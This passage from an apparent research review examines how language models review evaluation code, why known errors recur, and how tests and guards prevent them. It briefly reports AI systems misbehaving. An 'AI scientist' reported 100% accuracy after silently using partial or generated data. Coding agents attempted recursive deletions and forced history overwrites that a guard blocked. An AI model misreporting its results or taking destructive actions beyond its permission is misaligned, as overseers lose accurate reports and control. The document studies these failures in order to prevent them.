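| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 18.5% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.8% | 17.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2% | 12.0% | 48.6% |

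The other 14 models found between 3.3% and 23.9% of the real discrepancies. With 92 cases, the 95% interval for the top score runs from 37% to 57%, so the ranking of the leading models is unreliable. Some scores may be inflated because GPT-5 wrote the synthetic discrepancies, and because any real discrepancy that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrongly rejected would have been left out of the dataset. But newer models have since replaced these, and they may find more.

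Discrepancies were hardest to find when the code contained an important step that the paper left out. GPT-5 found 52% of these, compared with 68% of cases where the code used a different method from the one in the paper. A model can search the code for a step that the paper describes, but when the code has an extra step, the model has to judge whether the paper should have mentioned it. METR's penalty was one of these harder errors.

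Recall also fell as the amount of code increased. GPT-5 found 78% of discrepancies when the relevant files were within the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, and 51% when they extended beyond 131,000. Evaluators will probably get better results by sending the scoring script and its specification than by sending the whole repository.

The models' reports had higher precision than recall. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the reports that matched nothing in the dataset, and they found that 60 of GPT-5's 70 and 48 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 51 were correct. The dataset excludes bugs unrelated to the paper's description, so it doesn't measure how well models find them.

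#### What logs and code add

Reviewers often have only the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much this matters for papers by "AI scientist" systems, which carry out research projects from idea to finished paper. For each of four pitfalls, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 200 projects, half of which contained the pitfall.

| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
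|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy or unrepresentative benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

When given only the paper, the model performed at about chance level. Adding logs and code raised its detection rate from 47% to 78%, but it still flagged 30% of the sound projects. The systems seldom produced leakage or metric misuse, so the researchers had to plant these faults in some projects, and planted faults may be easier to spot.

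The projects also contained unplanned faults. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which limits the expected accuracy of any method to 80% or 70%. One system, The AI Scientist v2, still reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. Its code used only part of the supplied data or generated new data, and its papers did not always disclose this. An assertion that accuracy stays near or below the known limit would have stopped these runs.

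### Bugs that human reviewers missed

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda et al., 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 student projects from a graduate statistics course. The projects fit models of a hidden process, such as the spread of a disease, to noisy data. About five students had reviewed each project with access to its code, and the instructor had checked their reviews. The AI reviews came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four configurations, three of which included extra instructions on reviewing this kind of analysis.

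The AI reviewers found several silent errors that the students had missed:

- One program compared reported cases with the number of people currently infected instead of the number newly infected. A student had noticed that the model fitted badly but had not found the cause.
- Another group added immigration to its model but never rebuilt the model object. The results "with immigration" almost certainly came from the old model.
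- A function that should return a fixed probability drew a new random number each time, so identical inputs gave different likelihoods.

Only the configuration without extra instructions found the immigration bug. The instructions shifted the AI's attention to questions of method, such as whether the students had compared their model with a simpler one. They did not clearly increase the share of the students' criticisms that the AI also made, which was between 32% and 36% in all four configurations. The AI reviewers were weaker on interpretation. For example, one report attributed a flat likelihood curve to a failure of the fitting procedure, and only the human review raised the possibility that the data contain little information about that parameter.

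Some AI findings were wrong or exaggerated. One configuration rejected a comparison of models because of a false rule it had written for itself during an earlier review. All four configurations correctly noticed that a group had mislabelled an approximate curve, but they overstated how much this mattered. Lee and colleagues checked selected findings by hand and did not measure what share of all the findings was correct. The projects represent about two weeks of student work, so they probably contain more bugs than published analyses.

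For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge the correctness of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers submitted to *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The figure was 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. These differences are rough, since two scientists who judged the same criticism agreed on its correctness only 86% of the time. The figures also cover criticisms of every kind, not just those about code.

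In 28 comments, the scientists praised an AI reviewer for inspecting the submitted code and finding bugs, leakage and mismatches with the paper. One wrote that they rarely inspected code themselves because it takes so long. In another 37 comments, they complained that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude criticised an air-pollution study for not correcting a known bias, although the study describes the correction and gives its equation. The equivalent mistake in a code review would be to report a check as missing when it is in another file.

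Adding AI reviewers brings less variety than adding human reviewers. Pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. This fits the earlier evidence that language models share mistakes.

### Code that looks correct without a specification

Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of 15 short functions and had language models review each function five times. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found all five in every run. In the other two experiments, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, and detection of individual bugs ranged from 0% to 100%. The table shows how many of the five runs were successful in the third experiment.

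| What the function handles | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude missed the error and stated the swapped values as the official rule.

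Small clues in the code also affected the results. In the second experiment, the original comments stated the correct conventions, so Zietsman had to replace them and start again. In the third, removing an unused import from the gas function lowered Amazon Q's score from five to two.

The repeated runs add little information because in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and function, all five runs succeeded or all five failed. The sample is effectively five functions, not 25 runs. Even if the textbook bugs were a random sample of such mistakes, finding all five would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 57%. Kwon's planted-defect study has the same weakness, with only eight files. Zietsman also wrote tests that caught all 15 bugs, but wrote them knowing where the bugs were.

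Evaluation code also depends on conventions. A reviewer who sees `rate = complied / len(calls)` can't tell whether it is a bug, because the correct denominator depends on why Model A's 100 calls failed. Evaluators should send the specification with the code. Without one, a model may also overlook problems in its own work. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that agents succeeded in only 6 to 25% of cases, where success meant completing a programming task and avoiding a defect that developers had discovered later. Popular code-review instructions did not help, but when the researchers described the defect, the agents succeeded 91% of the time on average.

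### How many reports are false

Suppose evaluators have 100 scripts and 20 contain a bug. A reviewer flags 70% of the scripts with a bug and 10% of those without. It therefore flags 14 of the 20 faulty scripts and 8 of the 80 sound ones, so 14 of its 22 reports (64%) are true. It also misses 6 bugs. In general, if a share $p$ of scripts has a bug, the detection rate is $t$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

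$$\text{share of reports that are true} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

The share of reports that are true falls when fewer scripts have bugs. If only 5 of the 100 scripts had a bug, the same reviewer would produce 3.5 true reports and 9.5 false ones on average, so only 27% of its reports would be true.

Some real reviewers raise far more false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested eight models on 47 planted defects and 69 clean changes to AI-written code. The most sensitive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught 46 of the defects but also rejected 40 of the clean changes. Most of the objections to clean changes were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests. The table applies the measured rates to 100 scripts, 20 of which have a bug.

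| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 70% | 10% | 14 | 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with logs and code, from Luo and colleagues | 78% | 30% | 16 | 24 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 58% | 20 | 46 | 30% |

These rates come from different kinds of code, so the table does not rank the models. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites another study with a similar pattern, in which language models caught nearly all planted flaws in statistical workflows but flagged 17 to 50% of the correct scripts.

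A linter with many questions can also often raise false alarms, even if each question rarely does. If each of 66 questions has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a sound file has a 48% chance of at least one. Samsonau's linter had about this false alarm rate per question on the 17 new papers. It produced 28 invalid reports on 45 files, which is just under 1% of the questions if it checked all 66 on each file. But only 54% of its reports were valid, because most questions don't apply to most files. Evaluators can reduce false alarms by switching off questions that are irrelevant to their code.

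### From a report to a permanent test

One way to filter reports is to accept only those that two reviews agree on. If the two reviews in the example above made independent errors, they would agree on about 10 of the 20 faulty scripts and 1 of the 80 sound ones. Nearly all of the remaining reports would be true, but half of the bugs would be lost, and shared mistakes would let more false alarms through. It is usually better to test each report directly:

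1. Ask the model for the line of code, the part of the specification it violates, and a small input that should give a wrong result.
2. Work out the correct result for that input by hand, then run the code. If the code is right, close the report and note why.
3. If the code is wrong, rerun the analysis on the stored responses with and without the fix, and deal first with bugs that change a published conclusion.
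4. If the specification doesn't settle the question, amend it before changing the code.
5. Save the small input as a test. Check that the old code fails it and the new code passes.

Suppose a model reports that the code for Model A counts network errors in the denominator. Ten responses are enough to check this:

```python
def test_network_errors_are_missing():
    verdicts = ["complied"] * 2 + ["refused"] * 7 + ["network_error"]
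    assert abs(compliance_rate(verdicts) - 2 / 9) < 1e-9
```

The faulty code returns 0.2 and fails the test, while the correct code returns 0.222. From then on, the test runs whenever somebody changes the program and requires no further model calls or reading time.

A test also protects against a bad fix. In one of the disease models studied by Lee and colleagues, people who lost their immunity should have moved from the recovered group to the susceptible group. The code added them to the susceptible group but never subtracted them from the recovered group. One AI reviewer proposed a correction that would also have subtracted people who had just recovered. Both versions would fail a test that the groups add up to the total population. The code also used the number of people infected, instead of the number recovered, to calculate how many lost immunity. Checking the total would not catch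 this second bug, so it needs a separate test that some people lose immunity over time when 1,000 are recovered and nobody is infected.

If a fault could occur in other scripts, evaluators can add an assertion or a linter question for it. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a fault in the measuring software that affected one arm of an experiment more than the other and produced a p-value of $9.5 \times 10^{-66}$. The automatic checks missed it, but a final review of the finished analysis caught it by examining why particular rounds were failing. After the researchers discarded the four affected measurements and repeated those they could, the p-value was 0.0625. They then changed the software so that the same fault stops the run.

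## Why known errors return

A saved test is worth the effort only if the bug would otherwise come back. Two errors persisted in fields outside AI even though scientists there warned each other about them for decades.

### Warnings in other sciences

Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when the effect it looks for is real. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen warned that studies in a leading journal had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. *Do Studies of Statistical Power Have an Effect on the Power of Studies?* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 1989) checked the same journal to see whether the warning had worked. Median power for a medium effect had fallen from 46% in 1960 to 37% in 1984. Only 2 of 64 experiments mentioned power, although citations of Cohen's book on the subject had risen from 4 in 1971 to 214 in 1987.

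Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer attribute the fall to procedures that adjust the significance threshold, such as corrections for multiple comparisons. With $n$ people in each of two groups, an effect of $d$ standard deviations and a critical value of $z$, power is roughly

$$\Phi\left(d\sqrt{n/2} - z\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a medium effect ($d = 0.5$) and 30 people per group, power is 49% at the usual threshold and 32% after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. Psychologists had corrected one known error in a way that made another worse.

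Statistical power may have improved eventually. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, analyzed 35,515 psychology papers from 1975 to 2017 and estimated power for medium effects at 59.3% overall, rising after 2010 to 68.3% in 2017. These figures come from more journals than Cohen's and rely on an optimistic assumption about study design, so they don't show how much power has risen since 1962. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* cites a lower estimate, a median of about 36% from nearly 8,000 papers. Even by Schneck's estimates, the clearest improvement came almost half a century after Cohen's 1962 warning.

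Low power is expensive to avoid because researchers have to recruit more people. The second error is more like an analysis bug because it is easy to avoid and gives no warning. When researchers open a list of genes in Microsoft Excel, the program turns names such as *MARCH1* into dates. Biologists reported the problem in 2004. In 2016, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* drew wide attention by reporting it in 704 of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files (19.6%).

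In *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues expected the rate to fall after that warning. They screened 166,139 genomics articles with a script and opened every suspicious file by hand.

| Year | Papers with Excel gene lists | Papers with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 936 | 282 | 30.1% |
| 2015 | 1,491 | 490 | 32.9% |
| 2016 | 1,579 | 471 | 29.8% |
| 2017 | 1,412 | 440 | 31.2% |
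| 2018 | 1,653 | 464 | 28.1% |
| 2019 | 1,823 | 591 | 32.4% |
| 2020 | 2,223 | 698 | 31.4% |

The rates are higher than 19.6% because the study covered more journals and its script also recognised dates that Excel had stored as five-digit numbers. The pooled rates were 31.8% for 2014–2015 and 30.8% for 2017–2020. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a rise of about 1 percentage point to a fall of about 3, so the warning could have helped a little at most. *BMC Bioinformatics* had published the original report in 2004, but 19 of its 77 papers with gene lists still had errors.

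The committee that names human genes then renamed 27 of them, so that *MARCH1* became *MARCHF1*. According to *The importance of being the HGNC*, users often "had no idea the auto-correction was occurring". *Control Data Conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* describes a setting that Microsoft later added to turn the conversion off. The conversion is still on by default, so the setting helps only people who already know about the problem, and it doesn't work while a macro is running.

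It is unclear whether renaming the genes has worked. *Gene Updater* found date errors in 28 of 81 files (34.6%) from June 2022 that contained gene names. The comparable figure for 2014–2020 is 21.5%, but the newer sample is small and may over-represent badly affected journals, because it was drawn from a dashboard that tracks these errors. Many other species still have genes whose names can be converted to dates.

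### Roth's case for enforcement

Roth attributes data leakage to a lack of enforcement rather than a lack of knowledge, arguing that researchers have known how to prevent it for over a decade, yet reviewers have found it in 648 papers. On this view, software should reject an analysis that has leakage, as the workflow grammar does, instead of relying on people to remember the rules.

Roth's evidence against guides and checklists comes from other papers. One found leakage in a substantial fraction of neuroimaging studies, despite guides to best practice. Another found that leaked results had entered meta-analyses, despite reporting checklists such as REFORMS, which is for research that uses machine learning. Both findings show that guidance is not sufficient, but neither shows how many errors it prevented, which would require comparable studies done with and without it. The second finding is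 especially weak evidence because REFORMS dates from 2024 and the paper on meta-analyses from 2025, so most of the pooled studies were probably finished before their authors could have used the checklist.

The gene names support part of Roth's argument. When Abeysooriya and colleagues tested four spreadsheet programs, Excel and Google Sheets converted the names, while LibreOffice and Gnumeric left them unchanged. A biologist who uses LibreOffice avoids the error without knowing about it. This is a case for better defaults, but it doesn't show that checklists are useless.

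How well a checklist works also depends on when people use it. A researcher who fills one in just before submission has already chosen the scorer and seen the results. If the same question comes up when the program loads the test data, the answer can still change the analysis.

### A guard that only one parser had

The parser that mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer shows how an error can return within a single project. Gringras had already prevented this mistake in the study's main parser, which compared each extracted letter with the options for that benchmark. Gringras wrote the scorer for the agent frameworks later, "under somewhat more time pressure", and left the comparison out.

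Nothing in the project required the second scorer to use the first one's check. The correct code was in the same project, so ignorance can't explain the omission, and the paper has one author, so neither can a change of staff. Language models helped substantially with the scoring code, so the author may not have written either parser.

The frameworks' BBQ prompts also omitted the answer options, which the main pipeline had included. The new code therefore lacked two of the main pipeline's safeguards, which makes a single slip of memory a less likely explanation. Even the repair didn't reuse the main parser's check, so the repaired scorer accepts any letter from A to E, although the factual questions have only options A and B.

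Time pressure probably contributed, although the only evidence is the author's later account. Such pressure matters less when the safe version is also the quickest to write. If the second scorer had called the main parser, Gringras would have written less code and got the check without extra work.

Gringras calls both false findings "directionally compelling". Gringras found the faults by reading the raw prompts and responses and by comparing how many responses were left in each group after parse failures. A program can make that comparison and stop if one framework has far fewer usable responses than another.

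### How lessons get lost

Gringras's project had already put the lesson into code, but had not applied that code to the new code path. More often, nobody publishes the lesson. Thomson and colleagues report that from 2013 to 2022, *TACL*, a leading journal of language research, published only one correction for a flaw in running an experiment. The field's main archive still offers the uncorrected version of that paper. A researcher starting a similar project would have to rediscover most such flaws.

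An error can also go unnoticed because it improves the results. Reiter describes a student whose simple model scored 100% on a difficult task. Reiter suspected that the test data had leaked into the training data, and advises researchers to look for faults when results seem too good to be true. A smaller improvement would probably not have aroused suspicion, so errors that raise scores only slightly can last longer.

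Stronger evidence suggests that researchers treat welcome and unwelcome results differently. Schneck compared the number of published p-values just below 0.05 with the number just above it. If nobody selected results, the two numbers should be about equal, but the excess below 0.05 was large enough to imply substantial selection. The method can't distinguish researchers who left out disappointing results from those who changed the analysis until it became significant. It also doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked the code, so it supports the claim about scrutiny only indirectly.

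A well-understood error can persist because avoiding it takes time. *The natural selection of bad science* argues that low statistical power persists because journals publish positive findings and careers depend on publications. Small studies are quicker and cheaper, so researchers who run them can publish more. In this account, more warnings won't help much because researchers who ignore them have more successful careers. Evaluators who must publish results within days of a model's release face a similar incentive to skip checks, although nobody has measured its effect on their code.

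There is less evidence on staff turnover. A new employee may repeat a mistake that a former colleague had learned to avoid, but errors also recur when nobody leaves. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures by AI agents in a repository that one person maintained. At least 39 recurred after a fix.

AI coding tools may spread faulty patterns because they learn from code that contains them. Roth argues that a language model asked to build a classifier will evaluate it on the test set, since most examples in its training data do so, but gives no figure for how often this happens. Agents can also copy faults from the project they are working on. Sharma (2026) observes in *ContextCov* that they often imitate nearby code even when it contradicts the project's written rules. An agent asked to add a parser might copy the first existing parser it reads, even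 if that parser lacks the guard.

### Written instructions for coding agents

An agent keeps nothing from earlier sessions except what somebody has written down. Programmers can put rules in a file such as `AGENTS.md`, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Experiments from 2026 measured how well such rules prevent repeated mistakes.

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 14 sequences of programming tasks. Each sequence began with a task on which all three had written code that worked but had a security flaw. After seeing the failing security tests, the agents fixed 85.7% of the flaws. In a new session, they were given other tasks that invited the same class of flaw. They reintroduced it in 26.7% of runs, almost as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (27.5%).

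The agents never wrote down lessons unprompted, but when the researchers asked them to, their notes cut the rate from 36.7% to about 15% on variants of the original task. The notes had no clear effect on different tasks with the same class of flaw, possibly because nearly half of the notes mentioned functions or fields from the original task.

In a separate test, Guo and colleagues gave agents with no earlier failure different kinds of written guidance:

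| Guidance | Runs with the flaw | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | |
| A one-line reminder about security | 25.3% | 2.2 points |
| All 218 principles from a published guide | 24.2% | 3.3 points |
| Only the relevant principles from the guide | 23.3% | 4.2 points |
| The relevant principle, restated for the class of code | 16.7% | 10.8 points |
| What the code for this task must check | 6.9% | 20.6 points |

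Only the last two reductions are clearly different from zero. The published principles directly addressed the flaw in 19 of the 27 later tasks, so the agents usually had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it. The most effective guidance is the least practical because whoever writes it must already know which flaw to expect in each task.

For analysis code, this suggests that "When a prompt has several responses, average them before computing a standard error" is a better instruction than "account for clustering". It specifies when to act and what to do, and it would still apply to the next evaluation. The study's findings may not carry over to analysis code, however, because all three agents ran on the same underlying model and security flaws may differ from statistical ones.

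Agents follow written rules more often when code checks their compliance. ContextCov translates a project's written rules into programs that inspect an agent's commands and edits and report violations. On 300 programming tasks, agents complied with 67.0% of the rules when they had only the text, and 88.3% when they also got feedback from the checks. When a language model reflected on the agent's compliance instead, the rate was 50.3%.

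Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found a similar contrast by replaying old failures in copies of the repository with and without their fixes. An agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check, but corrected them in both of the runs it completed with the check. A written rule against overestimating how long a task would take had no visible effect on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs both with and without the rule. These samples are tiny, but the results are consistent with the larger experiment on ContextCov.

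The timing of instructions also matters. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that stopped following its initial instructions in sessions with 30 or more tool calls. Reminders at the moment of action solved the problem, but some appeared so often that the agent got stuck responding to them.

Other studies seem to disagree about written rules:

- *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports that 115 of an agent's 142 failures resembled at least one later failure, even though the agent had adapted in between. The study judged resemblance by the similarity of error descriptions. It had no comparison without the adaptation, so the lessons could still have prevented many other failures.
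- *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports no recurrence of nine coding mistakes after programmers added a rule for each. The total of 74 opportunities counts the same few sessions once for each mistake. No mistake had more than ten sessions in which to recur, and zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.
- *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) finds that agents generally follow the instructions in such files and run more tests, but don't complete significantly more tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also finds no detectable gain in correctness from general style guides, though it could have missed a gain of up to 10 to 15 points.

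The last two studies measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they repeated a particular mistake. Agents that follow two-thirds of their instructions can be described as "generally" following them and still repeat known errors often.

### Errors that knowledge prevented

Knowing about an error may usually prevent it, despite all the published failures. A researcher who avoids a leak by remembering to split the data before choosing features doesn't publish a paper about avoiding it. If reviewers find 40 papers with leakage, warnings might have prevented none or 400 others, and the count would still be 40. An argument that relies only on a list of failures, such as Roth's use of the 648 papers, therefore can't show that warnings don't work.

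The rates for gene names are less vulnerable because they include the papers without errors, but they can also fail to show a benefit from warnings. Biologists who read the 2016 warning may have stopped making the mistake while newcomers started making it, and the 2004 report may already have lowered the rate before the screening began.

To estimate how many errors a lesson prevents, researchers need a comparison group that never received it. The share prevented is then

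$$q = 1 - \frac{\text{error rate with the lesson}}{\text{error rate without it}}$$

Guo and colleagues included such a group in their experiments, where $q$ is about 3% for having fixed the flaw in an earlier session, 12% for the full list of principles, 39% for a principle restated for the class of code, and 60% for an agent's own notes on a variant of the same task. The first two are indistinguishable from zero. Specific knowledge prevented many errors as long as the agent had it in front of it when it wrote the relevant code, so the claim that knowledge rarely prevents errors is too strong.

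Humans may remember their mistakes between sessions better than agents do. Evaluators could test this by asking programmers to write a scorer, giving half of them a page about known parser faults, and counting the faults in each group's scorers. They could use the same design to test a checklist, and to answer Roth's question about guidance and the one about the grammar.

### From an incident to a default

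After finding a bug, a team usually fixes the faulty line and perhaps warns colleagues. Creating a lasting safeguard against it takes three more steps, all of which the parser bug can illustrate.

The first is a test that the old code fails. Running it on every parser in the project, and not just the one that failed, would have caught the second scorer:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("parser", PARSERS)
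def test_pronoun_is_not_an_answer(parser):
    assert parser("I can determine that it is B", "AB") == "B"
```

An automated check that covers every parser in the list `PARSERS` takes a few minutes to write and almost no time to run. But somebody has to add each new parser to the list, and a programmer in a hurry may forget.

The second step is to move the guard into shared code:

```python
def extract_answer(text, options):      # options has no default value
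    letters = re.findall(r"\b[A-Z]\b", text)
    valid = [x for x in letters if x in options]
    return valid[-1] if valid else "unreadable"
```

The function that computes accuracy should accept raw responses and call `extract_answer` itself. A programmer who connects a new agent framework then gets the guard without knowing that it exists. Most of the work is moving the existing scorers to the shared function and rescoring stored responses to see what changes. Sharing also means that one bug can affect every result. This version has a bug that makes it read "B. A closer look confirms this" as A, because it keeps the last valid letter and doesn't distinguish the option "A" from the article "A". The next test should use that response.

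The third step is a default that stops the run when a required condition fails. For the missing BBQ options, the program can check every prompt before it calls the model:

```python
if not all(option in prompt for option in option_texts):
    raise ValueError("The prompt lacks an answer option")
```

This check gives a clear result because a prompt either contains the options or doesn't, but a limit on failure rates sometimes stops a sound run. Suppose 1% of calls normally fail and the program stops when the rate in any group reaches 2%. With 1,000 calls in a group, normal failures reach that limit by chance about 0.3% of the time. With 50 calls, a single failure is enough, and the chance is 39%. Evaluators who see a false alarm in every third pilot will soon switch the check off, so small runs need a limit based on the number of calls.

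#### How safeguards decay

| Safeguard | Main cost | How it decays |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Reading time, or tokens for an agent | Rules accumulate until people and agents overlook them |
| Test | A few minutes to write | New code falls outside it, or somebody changes the expected result to make it pass |
| Guard in shared code | Moving old code, and a wider effect if the guard is wrong | Programmers copy the function and edit the copy |
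| Default that stops the run | Interrupted runs and false alarms | People raise the limit or turn the check off |

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's records show several kinds of decay within six weeks. Each new documentation check stopped the form of error it was written for, but a different form appeared within one to nine days. A guard against a destructive Git command missed versions with an extra option in the middle and blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command. One fix, a timer that synchronised copies of the repository, caused new conflicts while agents were working. The rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days, and started growing again after the author cut them by about a third.

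Some rules had probably become unnecessary. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi removed a rule that told agents to read the newest log entry first, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still did so in all three runs. Three runs are too few to show that the rule is useless, but such replays are quick and cheap. Running 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and retesting the rule after an upgrade.

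Guards in analysis code need a different test, because their purpose doesn't depend on which model writes the code. Evaluators can occasionally put the original bug back, as they would to measure a test suite, and confirm that the run stops. If the run continues, somebody has bypassed the guard or changed the code around it. Once a guard passes this test, evaluators can delete any written rule that duplicates it.

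Each guard should log when it stops a run and when somebody overrides it, because prevented errors otherwise leave no trace. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found from session logs that one guard had blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts to overwrite the shared history by force. A guard that people override every time is probably wrong. If a guard never fires, putting the original bug back in will show whether it still works.
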